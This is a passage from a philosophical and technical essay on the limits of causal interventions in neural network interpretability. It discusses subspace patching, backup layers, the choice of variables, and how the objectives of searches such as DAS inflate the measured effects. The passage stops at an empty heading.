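#### Training patches to stay close

As a partial remedy, they add a penalty to DAS. If a patch is supposed to produce an activation in which one variable is u and another is w, they average the natural activations that the hypothesis labels with those values. The result, h_CL, is called a counterfactual latent vector. With ĥ as the patched activation, the penalty is

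L_CL = ½‖ĥ − h_CL‖² − ½cos(ĥ, h_CL)

They multiply this by an adjustable weight and add it to the usual DAS objective. On a Llama-based model with 7 billion parameters, small weights reduced divergence without lowering interchange accuracy.

They then replaced the usual objective with a version of the penalty that applies only to the causal directions. On artificial data with ten classes, this reduced the earth mover's distance along the causal directions from 0.032 to 0.007, while interchange accuracy stayed above 99%. The resulting directions also worked better on classes outside the training data. Across 30 training runs, accuracy was about 3.4 percentage points lower for each 0.1 increase in the distance. However, these runs mixed three training methods, so the correlation may partly reflect other differences between the methods.

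One weakness of the penalty is that an average of natural activations need not be natural. In their example, the average of the two A examples isn't classified as A. The method also uses the hypothesis to select which activations to average. They acknowledge that a smaller divergence only lowers the risk of activating hidden pathways.

### Backup parts and false negatives

Silent pathways can also cause the opposite error, making an important part look unimportant. When a researcher removes a part that normally produces a behavior, a silent backup can take over, so the behavior continues.

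In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied this using a language model with 7 billion parameters. They gave it 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as which sport a player is known for, and measured each layer's importance in two ways. The direct effect is what a layer adds to the score of the model's chosen word, with every other component held at its normal value. The total effect is how much that score changes when they replace the layer's output with its output on another prompt and let later layers respond.

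For most layers and prompts, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, even though removing a layer should also disrupt the layers that depend on it. When the researchers replaced the output of attention layer 18, for instance, attention layer 20 compensated by contributing more than usual. Compensation was strongest for the middle layers, where later layers restored about 70% of the lost score. If a layer normally adds 10 points and later layers make up 7 of them, an experimenter who looks only at the final output will see a loss of 3.

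Some of this compensation comes from components that were already active rather than from quiet backups. Some late MLP layers normally lower the score of the leading word, and they lower it less when attention stops promoting that word. After layer 23 of 32 was removed, changes in later layers closely tracked the lost contribution (92% of variance explained), and nearly all of the response came from these MLP layers.

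Kevin Wang and colleagues had already found backup heads in GPT-2 Small and suspected that dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network, caused them. But McGrath and colleagues found similar compensation in a model trained without dropout, so dropout cannot be the only explanation. McGrath and colleagues guess that training itself occasionally breaks components and so rewards redundancy. Later studies of how layers compensate for one another include *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) and *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026).

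Measuring the direct effect corrects the false negative because it keeps the backups from responding, just as holding G2 inactive does in the example of the two gene complexes. But it also puts the network in a state that probably no input produces, where layer 18 has changed and layer 20 behaves as though it hadn't. A strict ban on unnatural states would therefore rule out the measurement that reveals layer 18's normal contribution.

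### Preemption

Philosophers call the backup problem preemption. A hospital runs on mains electricity and has a generator that starts if the mains fails. The mains keeps the lights on, but the lights would have stayed on without it. Andreas and Günther observe in *The Epochetic Analysis of Causation Compared to Counterfactual Accounts* that an effect does not counterfactually depend on a redundant cause, so a theory that equates causation with counterfactual dependence gives the wrong answer. *Advertisement for a Sketch of an Outline of a Proto-Theory of Causation* describes cases in which we can interrupt the first chain of events at any point and the backup chain will still produce the effect.

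Woodward handles most of these cases with his account of what causes particular events, which holds other variables at their actual values. If we keep the generator off and cut the mains, the lights go out, so the mains is a cause. Ward notes that this simple rule fails when two active causes are each sufficient, and that Woodward then needs a more complicated one. McGrath and colleagues suggest that philosophical work on the causes of particular events may help decide whether to attribute an output to the original layer or its backups.

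This approach helps with false negatives but does little about false positives. If we move a dormant direction while holding everything else at its actual value, the output changes, so the direction's staying at zero counts as a cause of the actual output. In the same way, a driver's not braking is a cause of the car reaching the junction. To explain why outputs differ across natural inputs, we still need something like Waters's requirement that the cause actually varies.

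### Should interventions stay within natural values?

The argument for the restriction is that a network in a state it never normally enters may behave in ways unrelated to its normal operation. If a researcher inserts only combinations of activations that inputs can produce, the patch cannot activate a pathway that stays inactive on all those inputs.

However, a strict restriction would give up much of what makes interventions useful. If a and b always vary together on natural inputs, only an unnatural combination can show which of them affects the output. For the same reason, pushing a barometer's needle while the air pressure stays constant is a better test of whether the needle affects the weather than waiting for the weather to change.

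Mechanisms also include parts that rarely do anything. A boiler's safety valve stays shut in normal operation, but a diagram without it would be a poor guide for someone deciding whether to raise the pressure. In *Mechanisms revisited*, Woodward (2011) argues along these lines that "actualist" conceptions of causation cannot replace difference-making ones in describing how mechanisms behave.

But the valve opens under conditions that the boiler might meet. A dormant pathway may be similar, if other kinds of text activate it, but the comparison fails if no possible input does. We cannot determine which is the case from a dataset of similar sentences.

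I think a better rule would restrict the route an intervention takes rather than the values it inserts. This rule allows the patch on b, because b still affects the output through its sign as usual, even though its combination with a is new. It rules out the patch that activates the silent third unit. It also permits direct-effect measurements, as long as the layer's own contribution follows its usual route.

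#### What would decide a particular case

The decisive evidence for a claim about normal operation on a stated set of inputs is how components downstream of the patched site behave without intervention. The components that carry the patch's effect should already vary across those inputs, in the same direction and by a similar amount as they do under the patch. The MLP direction in GPT-2 does badly on this test because the patched output varies with name order in the opposite way to the layer's normal output.

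If the claim covers everything the network might do, the researcher should look for an input that activates the pathway. Finding one settles the question for that kind of input. Failing to find one is weak evidence that none exists, unless the search was exhaustive, which is feasible for a logic gate but not for a language model.

Someone who only claims to be able to control the network doesn't need to show that the pathway is ever active on natural inputs. They should test the intervention in the contexts where they plan to use it, because its side effects may appear in only some of them.

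A small effect from removing a part is not enough to show that the part doesn't matter. The researcher should also check which later components changed their contributions, then hold those components at their normal values and remove the part again. If the output now changes substantially, the part normally contributes to it, and the later components were compensating for its removal.

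## Does a clean intervention depend on how the variables are chosen?

We have to specify which variables make up a pathway before we can ask whether it varies on natural inputs. In the three-unit network, where h = (x, 0, x) and y = 2·h2 + h3, the hidden layer's state is a point in three-dimensional space. We can describe that point by the values of the three neurons or by its coordinates along any other three axes. Woodward's conditions refer to X, Y and Y's other causes, but they don't determine which quantities to treat as variables.

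In *The Problem of Variable Choice*, Woodward (2015) points out that many methods of causal inference lead to different conclusions about the same system when researchers describe it with different variables. He assumes that some choices are better than others and defends several criteria for choosing. For neural networks, the choice of variables can determine whether a patch counts as an ideal intervention.

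### One patch, two verdicts

An intervention is surgical if it affects the outcome only through its target, and fat-handed if it also changes other causes of the outcome. A badly chosen variable can blur this distinction. Total cholesterol, for example, is roughly the sum of two kinds of cholesterol, one associated with more heart disease and the other with less. A diet could raise the total by raising either kind, so "raise total cholesterol" doesn't describe a single intervention with a single effect. *Well defined interventions and causal variable choice* notes that this ambiguity would remain even in a study with no confounding or random error, because it comes from the choice of variable.

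The coordinate along the disputed direction, v = (1, 1, 0)/√2, has the same fault. It equals (h1 + h2)/√2, so it is a total too. Suppose we run the network on x = 1 and want to set this coordinate to 3/√2, the value it has when x = 3. We can do so in several ways:

| Change | Hidden state | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Raise h1 by 2 | (3, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Raise h2 by 2 | (1, 2, 1) | 5 |
| Raise both by 1 | (2, 1, 1) | 3 |

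Subspace patching always makes the change in the last row because it keeps the coordinates perpendicular to v fixed. The patch is surgical if our variables are the coordinate along v and two coordinates perpendicular to it, but fat-handed if our variables are the neurons, since it changes h1 and h2 together. Someone who used it to test h1 would wrongly conclude that h1 affects the output, when h2 produces the entire effect.

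We can't avoid choosing which variables to use by including h1, h2 and the coordinate along v in the same set. Woodward's definition requires that we can change X while holding the other variables fixed, but fixing h1 and h2 also fixes the coordinate along v.

### Intervening on a whole

Philosophers of biology faced a related problem with wholes and parts. In *Explaining the Brain* (2007), Carl Craver asked how scientists show that a part is a component of a mechanism and doesn't just happen to be there. He answered that they can change the behaviour of the whole by intervening on the part, and change the part by intervening on the whole. He called this mutual manipulability, and required both interventions to be ideal in Woodward's sense.

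Baumgartner and Gebharter, in *Constitutive relevance, mutual manipulability, and fat-handedness*, argue that no intervention on a whole can meet this requirement. Their example is the mimosa, a plant that folds its leaves when something touches it. Potassium ions leave certain cells, the pressure in those cells drops, and the tissue collapses. A drug that blocks the potassium channels intervenes on a part. Touching the plant looks like an intervention on the whole, but it fails for the following reasons:

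1. The folding consists of these processes in the cells, so it can't change unless at least one of them changes.
2. Anything that changes the folding therefore also changes at least one of the processes.
3. The folding does not cause the processes, because a whole does not cause its own parts.
4. The touch must therefore reach the cells by a route that bypasses the folding, which an ideal intervention may not do.

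The same reasoning applies to every mechanism, so Craver's test, taken strictly, would imply that nothing is ever a component of anything. The problem arises only for interventions on the whole, because a part can change without the whole changing.

In 2011, Woodward amended his conditions to deal with variables that depend on each other in non-causal ways. An intervention on X may now also affect the outcome through the variables that make up X, and the researcher doesn't have to hold those variables fixed. Touching the mimosa then counts as an intervention on the folding. But Baumgartner and Gebharter show that the amended conditions also make the folding and the ion release causes of each other. To avoid this, they add the requirement that a cause must be able to change strictly before its effect. A whole and its parts change together, so neither can count as a cause of the other.

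Even then, changing the whole and watching the parts proves little, since the touch could separately cause both the folding and the ion release. They therefore suggest treating fat-handedness as evidence. If every known way of making the leaves fold also changes something in those cells, the best explanation is that the folding consists of what happens in the cells. *Why there isn’t inter-level causation in mechanisms* also uses fat-handed interventions to explain how wholes and parts can change together without causing each other.

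In a network, we know what the coordinate along v consists of because we defined it. The patch along v meets Woodward's amended conditions, since the neurons it moves are the ones that make up the coordinate. But the interventions in the other two rows of the table, where the output is 1 or 5, also meet them. The amendment therefore removes the objection that the patch is fat-handed, while leaving the variable's effect ambiguous.

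Craver, Glennan and Povich add in a footnote to *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited* that fat-handedness misleads us when an intervention changes two variables that could each have produced the effect independently. This is true of h1 and h2, though not of a whole and its part. The patch along v is therefore poor evidence about either neuron, but it may still be good evidence about the coordinate.

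### Craver's revised test

In the same paper, Craver and colleagues stop trying to intervene on wholes. They treat a phenomenon as a process with a start and an end, and ask what lies causally between the two. Their example is the roundworm *C. elegans*, which backs up when something touches its head. To show that a particular touch-sensitive neuron is a component of this mechanism, researchers can do three experiments:

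- Touch the head while silencing the neuron, and see whether the worm still backs up normally.
- Stimulate the neuron directly, and see whether the worm backs up.
- Touch the head, and see whether the neuron becomes active as the worm backs up.

The activity that the researchers produce artificially must also be the same kind as the activity that a touch produces, and in an overlapping range. Suppose a touch makes the neuron fire in oscillating bursts, but the researchers stimulate it with a steady train of 80 pulses a second. Both are "activation", but the stimulation doesn't show that the bursts do anything. Similarly, strong enough stimulation can kill the neuron, but that doesn't mean the neuron's death is part of the worm's normal response to the touch of a hair.

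The MLP direction in GPT-2 seems to fail the matching condition, because the patched layer produces an output unlike its normal one. The three-unit network shows that whether the condition holds depends on which variable we compare. If we run the network on x = 3 and patch in the coordinate along v from a run on x = 0, the hidden state becomes (1.5, −1.5, 3) and the output falls from 3 to 0. Patching the coordinate from x = 3 into x = 1 raises the output to 3. The coordinate also changes whenever the input does, and every value we insert is one that some input produces, so the coordinate passes all three experiments and meets the matching condition. The neuron h2 fails the matching condition because the patch in the second experiment sets it to 1, while inputs always leave it at 0.

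Craver and colleagues present their test as sufficient, so the coordinate along v should be a component. But they also say that being a component means lying on a continuous causal process from start to end, and there is no such process among the neurons. The input determines h1, which affects nothing, while h2 affects the output but doesn't depend on the input. The coordinate along v connects the input to the output only because we defined it as the sum of h1 and h2.

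Baumgartner and Casini (2025) raise other objections in *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation*. Touching the worm changes the input to the process, whereas changing the process itself would mean something like rewiring its brain. They conclude that the revised test reduces the relation between wholes and parts to ordinary causation. That reduction matters less for neural networks, where researchers mostly want to know the causal sequence from input to output.

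Their other complaint, which is more serious for localization claims, is that failing the revised test doesn't show that something is not a component. Craver and colleagues acknowledge that the test misses some components. Removing one kidney may have no visible effect because the other compensates, and nobody can make a bicycle move by stimulating the bracket that holds the pedal spindle in place. A researcher who wants to say that GPT-2 handles name order in the attention heads and not in the MLP needs a test that can rule out the MLP.

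### Rotating the three-unit network

We can now check the point that Makelov and colleagues concede, that rotating the axes would reverse the roles of h3 and v. Keep v, and add two directions at right angles to it and to each other:

p = (1, −1, 2)/√6

q = (−1, 1, 1)/√3

We take the dot product of each direction with h = (x, 0, x) to get the value along it, and with the output weights, (0, 2, 1), to get its weight.

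| Axis | Value on input x | Weight to the output | Contribution to y | Role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h1 | x | 0 | 0 | Disconnected |
| h2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | Dormant |
| h3 | x | 1 | x | Carries the signal |
| v | x/√2 | √2 | x | Carries the signal |
| p | 3x/√6 | 0 | 0 | Disconnected |
| q | 0 | √3 | 0 | Dormant |

In the rotated description, patching h3 is the suspicious intervention. It leaves the coordinate along v unchanged, moves the coordinate along p, which doesn't affect the output, and gives the coordinate along q a value that no input produces. If x goes from 1 to 3, the patch raises the coordinate along q from 0 to 2/√3, which is multiplied by the weight of √3 to give the extra 2 in the output. The patch along v looked suspicious in the same way when we described it in terms of neurons.

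No intervention on the hidden layer can show which description is right. Every such intervention moves the layer from one point to another, and the output depends only on the new point, not on the axes used to describe it. Both descriptions give the right output for every point, and natural inputs produce the same points under both. The theorem of Sutter and colleagues relies on very flexible translations to make an algorithm fit, but here a rotation is enough.

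There are also more than two candidates. A direction s of length 1 can carry the signal in some set of perpendicular axes whenever

(s·(1, 0, 1)) × (s·(0, 2, 1)) = 1

This is also the condition for a patch along s to transfer the other run's answer exactly. When it holds, removing the parts along s from the natural activations and the output weights leaves two perpendicular remainders. The activation remainder is therefore disconnected, and the weight remainder is dormant. Infinitely many directions satisfy the equation and so pass the interchange test perfectly, and in this network there is no more reason to call one of them the signal than another.

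### Two signals that cancel

We can also keep h3 as a signal and say that the first two neurons contain two more signals. The contribution to the output is +x along v and −x along (1, −1, 0)/√2, so the two contributions cancel.

Philosophers know this pattern from a 1976 example by Germund Hesslow. Contraceptive pills can cause thrombosis (blood clots), but they also prevent pregnancy, which can itself cause thrombosis. If the two effects happen to cancel out, taking the pill doesn't change the overall risk, but it would be odd to conclude that the pill has nothing to do with thrombosis.

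Woodward's theory deals with this by distinguishing total causes from contributing causes. If the influences balance, the pill isn't a total cause of thrombosis, because giving it to people doesn't change how often thrombosis occurs. But it is a contributing cause, because a chain of direct causes leads from the pill to thrombosis, and changing whether someone takes the pill changes the risk if we hold fixed everything off that chain, including pregnancy.

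Someone who thinks the MLP direction in GPT-2 is real can use the same distinction. They can argue that patching the direction measures a contribution that something else in the layer normally offsets, which is why patching the whole layer measures a total effect close to zero.

The analogy is weaker than it looks, however, because the pill's effects on clotting and on pregnancy are separate processes, and one often occurs without the other. A woman who couldn't become pregnant anyway gets the extra risk without the protection. In the three-unit network, the two coordinates both equal x/√2 on every input, so they always vary together. A single weighted sum combines their contributions, so no part of the network receives one without the other.

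The two cancelling directions also differ from attention heads that work against each other. Each of those heads computes and writes its own output, so we can observe them separately and look for inputs on which only one is active. We constructed the two directions by taking the sum and difference of a disconnected direction and a dormant one, which we can do with any such pair.

Whether the input contributes to the output through the first two neurons again depends on our variables. There is no such path if we list h1 and h2, but there are two if we list the two diagonal directions instead. In 2008, Woodward removed this relativity from his general notion of a cause by saying that X causes Y if it does so relative to at least one set of variables. *Variable relativity of causation is good* (2022) defends the older, relative version, on the grounds that the theory is supposed to give us concepts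 that help us work out how to manipulate things. The older version seems better for localization claims, because "at least one set" is far too easy to satisfy when we can rotate the axes freely.

### Are heads and layers the right units?

Makelov and colleagues accept that their use of the word "illusion" depends on treating architectural parts, such as attention heads and MLP layers, as the units of explanation. Their defence begins with a difference between the three-unit network and a real one. Let h1 and h2 again stand for an MLP layer and h3 for the residual stream. The direction v lies inside the MLP layer, but p and q each mix the MLP layer with the residual stream. To make v the only signal, we have to ignore the boundary between the two, because any description that respects it must also include an opposite signal that cancels v.

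They then argue that the boundary is worth respecting because heads and MLP layers do different kinds of work, so an explanation that mixed the two would probably be longer and less principled. There is also a mathematical reason to use neurons as the axes. An MLP layer applies its nonlinear function to each hidden neuron separately, so rotating the values before this step would change what the layer computes. The three-unit network has no nonlinear step, so nothing in it favours the neurons over any other axes.

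*The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) compares the units that researchers use when they look for the causes of a network's behaviour. Neurons, heads and layers are already part of the network, so researchers can find them without training anything extra, and can test neurons one by one. Researchers also use directions that don't line up with neurons, because these are more likely to stand for one recognisable concept, but finding them requires an additional tool, such as a classifier or an autoencoder. Mueller and colleagues think the right choice depends on the study's purpose, and they recommend looking for better units.

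The main objection to relying on architectural parts is that a trained network may have learned variables that spread over several of them. Engineers chose the boundaries between parts before training began, partly for convenience. The residual stream doesn't have natural axes, since components read from it and write to it in arbitrary directions. Makelov and colleagues admit that an explanation in terms of components doesn't automatically take precedence over one in terms of subspaces.

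But someone who says that the layer 8 MLP carries the name-order signal has already accepted the MLP, an architectural part, as a unit. They can't defend this localization claim by rotating the axes so that the MLP and the stream mix, because "in the MLP" would then no longer refer to a specific part of the network. They could still say that the signal exists and that the MLP contains an equal and opposite one, but this is a different and much less natural claim.

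### What could favour one set of variables

Franklin-Hall thinks this is a general weakness of Woodward's theory. She argues that, because the theory puts no effective constraints on variables, it either gives us no reason to prefer high-level explanations to low-level ones or leads us to choose explanations that are too abstract. An unrestrained preference for abstraction would reduce the explanation of the three-unit network to "the output equals the input", which is true but leaves out the hidden layer. We need another reason to prefer one set of variables, and there are several candidates.

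One reason to prefer some variables over others is how training shaped the weights. We have more reason to count a direction as part of the mechanism if training produced it than if it would also exist with random weights. This is why the random-weights control is evidence against the MLP direction. However, training doesn't always single out a set of axes. If a layer is purely linear and we use ordinary gradient descent, rotating the initial weights gives the same trained network with its hidden layer rotated. The nonlinear step in a real MLP breaks this symmetry. So does Adam, which is used to train many language models, because it scales the changes to each weight separately.

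We could also ask whether the network uses a variable for more than one task. A direction that carries the order of names in many kinds of sentence, and that many later components read, is more plausible than one that matters only for the task the researcher studied. But successful patches on several tasks would not be enough to show that the network uses the direction. A misleading direction in an MLP layer copies its information from the residual stream, so patching it could work on every task for which the stream carries that information. The researcher would need to show that the layer's *normal* output depends on the variable in each task.

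We can't choose the axes for the three-unit network by simplicity alone. Both sets of axes we have been comparing need a signal, a disconnected direction and a dormant one. If we take (1, 0, 1)/√2 as the signal instead, nothing disconnected varies, because all natural activations lie along this direction. If we take (0, 2, 1)/√5, nothing is dormant, because this is the only direction that the output reads. Both of these descriptions are simpler than the original two, but simplicity doesn't decide between them, because the first is the simplest description of what the layer contains and the second is the simplest description of what the output reads from it.

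Stability is probably the most promising approach, because it uses evidence from outside the layer. Suppose a disturbance adds an amount e to h1. In the neuron description, nothing else changes, and the output stays at x because it doesn't depend on h1. In the rotated description, the contribution along v becomes x + e, and the previously dormant direction q has to contribute exactly −e to keep the output at x. The rotated description is a poor one because it needs a perfectly timed correction for every such disturbance.

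The rotated description would be more stable if disturbances usually arrived along p. The neurons would then be the variables that needed a correction, since h2 and h3 would both change and their effects would cancel. Which description is more stable therefore depends on what disturbs the layer, so we have to look at the components before it. We can do this in a transformer because those components are separate and write to the stream at known points. Suppose changing one of them alone alters the signal in the stream but leaves the MLP's hidden neurons unchanged, and the model's answer changes accordingly. Then the variable that the answer follows is in the stream.

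## Does the measured effect come from the network or from the search for it?

Researchers usually find a direction with a search such as DAS rather than picking it by hand. Every patch made during the search can meet Woodward's conditions, which apply to one intervention at a time and don't cover how the researcher chose the variable. But the search selects a direction because patching it works well, so the size of its effect is weaker evidence about the network than it seems.

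DAS, introduced in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023), leaves the network's weights unchanged, so it can't teach the network anything, but it can still pick an unrepresentative part of it. Researchers often treat a successful search as conclusive. Sutter and colleagues note that users of DAS assume a low training loss is sufficient evidence for an abstraction. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) takes high interchange accuracy to mean that the causal hypothesis is "faithfully implemented".

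In published results, patching a learned part of a state often changes the output more than patching the whole state, although the whole contains the part. In the preprint *Whose Effect Is It?*, Toygar Tanyel and Serkan Ayvaz conclude that this excess comes largely from the objective used in the search rather than from the network.

### How a part can exceed the whole

They measure the output by the log odds of run A's answer over run B's. The total effect, T, is how much these log odds change when run A's input replaces run B's. They compare every learned direction with patching the whole state at the same site, because whole-state patching involves no training. Patching every position in a layer, or just the readout (the last state before the output), has an effect of exactly T. Patching a single position in a middle layer can have a different effect, which has to be measured.

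Let Δ be the difference between the two states, act_A − act_B, and let w be the gradient of the log odds, which gives how quickly they rise along each coordinate of the state. To first order, meaning for small changes, moving the state by u changes the log odds by w·u. A patch along a direction v of length 1 moves the state by (v·Δ)v, so the effects are

Whole state: w·Δ

Direction v: (w·v)(v·Δ)

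To average over many pairs of inputs, we collect the products of w and Δ in a symmetric matrix:

M = average of ½(wΔᵀ + Δwᵀ)

The mean effect of patching along v is then vᵀMv, and the mean effect of patching the whole state is the trace of M, the sum of its diagonal entries. For any complete set of perpendicular directions, the values of vᵀMv add up to the trace. Patching along one direction therefore has a larger mean effect than patching the whole state exactly when the mean effects along the remaining directions sum to a negative number.

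The largest effect that any single direction can have is the largest eigenvalue of M. For one pair of inputs, this is

½(w·Δ + |w||Δ|)

which is greater than w·Δ unless w and Δ point the same way. For almost any pair, then, some direction beats the whole state.

Tanyel and Ayvaz give an example with two coordinates, in which Δ = (1, 0) and w = (1, 1). The rows of M are (1, ½) and (½, 0), so the trace is 1 and the eigenvalues are 1.207 and −0.207. Patching along the first coordinate, the only one that differs between the runs, has an effect of 1, the same as patching the whole state. Patching along the best direction, which lies halfway between w and Δ, moves the state by (0.854, 0.354). This loses some of the real change but adds movement along the second coordinate. Patching along the perpendicular direction moves the state by (0.146, −0.354) and has an effect of −0.207. The effect is negative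 only because this patch has to undo the artificial movement along the second coordinate, not because a separate mechanism opposes the first.

If we change the gradient to (0, 1), patching the whole state has no effect, but patching along the best direction has an effect of ½. The first coordinate is now disconnected and the second is dormant. The best direction mixes the two equally, as Makelov and colleagues described.

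We can apply the same calculation to the three-unit network, where h = (x, 0, x) and y = 2·h2 + h3. If the input changes by δ, the first two units change by (δ, 0), and the gradient of y with respect to them is (0, 2). The rows of M are (0, δ) and (δ, 0), and its eigenvalues are δ and −δ. Patching both units has no effect, while patching along (1, 1)/√2 has an effect of δ, the same as changing the input. A search of these two units for the direction with the largest effect would therefore find the disputed direction. The result is exact because the network is linear.

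A search over all three units would find a worse direction, with an effect of ½(1 + √10)δ, or about 2.08δ, even though patching the whole state has an effect of only δ. If x is 1 in one run and 3 in the other, patching along this direction would raise the output from 1 to about 5.2, although neither input gives an output above 3. The search would select neither h3 nor the disputed direction, since each has an effect of exactly δ.

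### What the objective rewards

How far a search goes towards the largest effect depends on its objective, the quantity that training optimises. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) describes DAS as maximising interchange accuracy. Accuracy changes in jumps, so gradient descent can't optimise it directly, and in practice researchers use a smoother measure. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, describes this measure as the cross-entropy between the output the hypothesis predicts and the output of the patched network.

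When there is one right answer, cross-entropy is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gives that answer. Suppose that on run A's input the network gives "Paris" a probability of 0.7. A patch that transferred exactly what the network does would also produce 0.7, for a loss of 0.36. A patch that produced 0.99 would have a loss of 0.01, so the search would select it instead. In Makelov and colleagues' experiment on names, the search pushed the logit difference up or down directly, so a larger effect always scored better.

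Other objectives don't reward overshooting. One is the squared difference between a patch's effect and a target such as T. Bao and colleagues argued in 2026 that objectives which maximise a probability make interventions prone to overfitting. Their variant of DAS, CDAS, instead uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence to compare the patched network's probabilities for every possible next token with those from run A. If run A gives "Paris" 0.7, a patch that produces 0.99 scores worse than one that produces 0.7. A researcher can also skip the search and use the difference between the average states for two kinds of input, which is calculated without measuring the effect on the output.

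Tanyel and Ayvaz trained single directions at the readout with several of these objectives, starting from the same random directions for each objective. They used fourteen models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters, and 90 tasks on grammar, sentiment, facts and names. Not every model could do every task, which left 1,168 combinations of model and task.

| Objective | Effect at the readout |
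|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | Median of 1.64 to 3.00 times T, depending on the model |
| Squared error aimed at T | Median distance of 3.0% from T |
| Distribution matching (CDAS) | Median of 0.91 to 1.06 times T, depending on the model |

In 1,124 of the combinations, at least one direction had an effect clearly above T, and cross-entropy found such a direction in 1,096 of them. Training for ten times as long made little difference. CDAS was less reliable than its medians suggest, since its effects ranged from −0.15 to 1.95 times T across combinations.

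Most of the 28 cases in which cross-entropy did not exceed T support the explanation. In 27 of them, run B's answer was "ever", to which the models gave a median probability of less than 1%. Cross-entropy rewards lowering a competing answer only in proportion to that answer's probability, so the search gained almost nothing from making "ever" less likely, even though that would have raised the log odds considerably.

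A single angle also predicts how large the inflation can get. When a task has only two possible answers, nearly all pairs of inputs share the same gradient direction at the readout. If θ is the angle between this direction and the average change in the state, then

largest effect / whole-state effect = ½(1 + 1/cos θ)

The ratio is 1.5 at 60 degrees and about 3.4 at 80 degrees. The median angle in the experiments was 79.7 degrees. In thirteen of the models, the formula predicted the largest effect with a median error of 2.1 to 5.6%, before any direction was trained. The exception was Gemma-2, which limits the size of its final logits. A high score at the readout therefore mostly reflects this angle and the choice of objective. It gives little evidence of where the network computes the variable, because every influence on the output passes through the readout.

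The formula assumes that the pairs share one gradient direction. In the names task with twenty names, the pairs have many different gradients, and no single direction reached T in any model. With sixteen directions at once, cross-entropy again exceeded T in every model.

### Could the part be cleaner than the whole?

Someone who trusts the learned direction can object that a whole state contains much besides the variable of interest. If some of that other content pushes the output the opposite way, a direction that excludes it should have a larger effect than the whole state, and the excess would be a sign that the search succeeded.

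The tasks that test whether a model matches its verb to a singular or plural subject seemed open to this objection, because the original pairs changed the noun along with its number, for example from "senators" to "minister". If changing the noun counteracted changing the number, whole-state patching would understate the effect of number. Tanyel and Ayvaz therefore built pairs in which only the number changed. Cross-entropy still reached a median of 1.20 to 2.14 times T, depending on the model, compared with 1.17 to 2.09 on the original pairs. Changing only the noun had an average effect of zero. They acknowledge that the number-only pairs can't separate number from other features of the plural form.

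Whatever the network has learned, for any one pair, intervening on some direction has a larger effect than intervening on the whole state, unless w and Δ are perfectly aligned. We should therefore expect a larger effect even when the state contains no opposing variable. A particular direction may still isolate its variable well, but the researcher needs other evidence to show it.

Testing on new inputs doesn't remove the excess either, because a direction that overshoots on every sentence also overshoots on new ones. With new sentence templates for the names task, the cross-entropy direction still exceeded T in all 13 models tested. The excess often disappeared when the test sentences had a different construction or came from a very different template, but mainly because no direction exceeded T on those sentences. Held-out tests can show that a search has memorised particular names, as in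 the experiments of Sutter and colleagues, but they don't reliably detect inflated effects.

Interchange accuracy, the measure Wu and colleagues preferred, doesn't solve the problem either. If whole-state patching succeeds on every pair, two directions can both score 100% even if one has three times the effect of the other. If whole-state patching sometimes fails, the excess effect shows up as extra accuracy. At the readout, cross-entropy was significantly more accurate than whole-state patching in 555 of the 1,103 combinations in which its effect exceeded T. Whole-state patching at the readout reproduces run A, so in these cases the patched network did the task better than the unpatched network does.

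### Sites inside the network

Most localization claims concern sites before the readout. In the six smallest models, Tanyel and Ayvaz trained directions for 78 tasks at each region of the sentence in every second layer. Changing the input affected 18,221 of these sites. At 16,489 of them, cross-entropy DAS had a significantly larger effect than whole-state patching, by a median of 0.14 times T.

Patching one site alone can be an unfair reference. In the review "I thought this movie was sweet, I cherished it", both "sweet" and "cherished" carry the sentiment, so replacing the state at one of them may have little effect while the other still holds its original value. The researchers therefore also measured how much a site added when they patched it together with one other region in the same layer, and used whichever figure was larger on the training pairs. They call this the site's effect in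 its best context. The effect of DAS was still larger than this at 15,998 sites.

At 4,300 sites, the learned direction had a significant positive effect but whole-state patching did not, even in the best context. Most of these effects were small, with a median of 0.04 times T and nine in ten below 0.43, so the number of sites overstates the problem. Still, between 51% and 64% of DAS's total effect across all sites was beyond what whole-state patching produced, depending on the model and how the effects were added up.

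#### A route through attention

Much of this excess depends on attention. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small model, patching the whole state at "cherished" in layer 10 moved the answer by about 0.1T, while patching the learned direction moved it by 0.86T. When the researchers froze all later attention weights at their values from the unpatched run, the learned direction's effect fell to 0.09T.

A head's attention weights depend on a score for each earlier word. Let a be the gradient of a word's score with respect to the state there. To first order, whole-state patching changes the score by a·Δ, while the best single direction changes it by

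½(a·Δ + |a||Δ|)

This is the earlier formula with a in place of w. Even if the difference between the runs doesn't change the head's score, so that a·Δ = 0, a learned direction can raise the score by ½|a||Δ|. The head then copies more from a word that would otherwise get little attention weight. If the weight starts at 1%, the score has to rise by about 4.6 before the weight becomes large. A learned patch can raise the score that much even when whole-state patching leaves the weight low.

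This is a fairly concrete example of a dormant pathway. It is hard to spot from the size of the patch, because the movement along v is never longer than the natural difference Δ. Across all sites, freezing attention removed 58% of DAS's total excess over whole-state patching, while whole-state patching kept 90% of its effect. At the 4,300 sites where only the learned direction worked, freezing removed 75% of the learned effect. The formula explains only part of this, since it predicted where attention would matter no better than simple measures such as the size of the change in the state.

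#### Choosing a better target

Objectives that targeted T worked well at the readout but not at these earlier sites. A site that normally transmits a tenth of the information should produce about a tenth of T, so an objective that targets all of T again rewards inflated effects. With a squared-error objective targeting T, the learned effects exceeded those of whole-state patching by a median of 0.09T, compared with 0.11T for cross-entropy.

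CDAS has the same weakness, because its objective is to match run A's whole output wherever the patch is made. Whole-state patching had no significant positive effect at 4,630 sites. At 3,720 of these, CDAS had a significant effect that was also significantly larger than that of whole-state patching. The corresponding figure was 4,300 for cross-entropy and 4,354 for the squared error aimed at T.

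When the researchers instead used each site's own whole-state effect as the target for the squared error, the learned effects ended up close to that target. They also showed that a direction can exceed the whole-state effect without training. A direction halfway between the average change in the state and the average gradient, calculated without any search, had 2.11 times the total effect of whole-state patching.

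These results are good evidence that the objective determines the size of a learned effect, but not that a search with a better target finds the right direction. If the target is an effect of exactly δ in the three-unit network, both h3 and the disputed direction meet it equally well, as do infinitely many other directions.

### The route test

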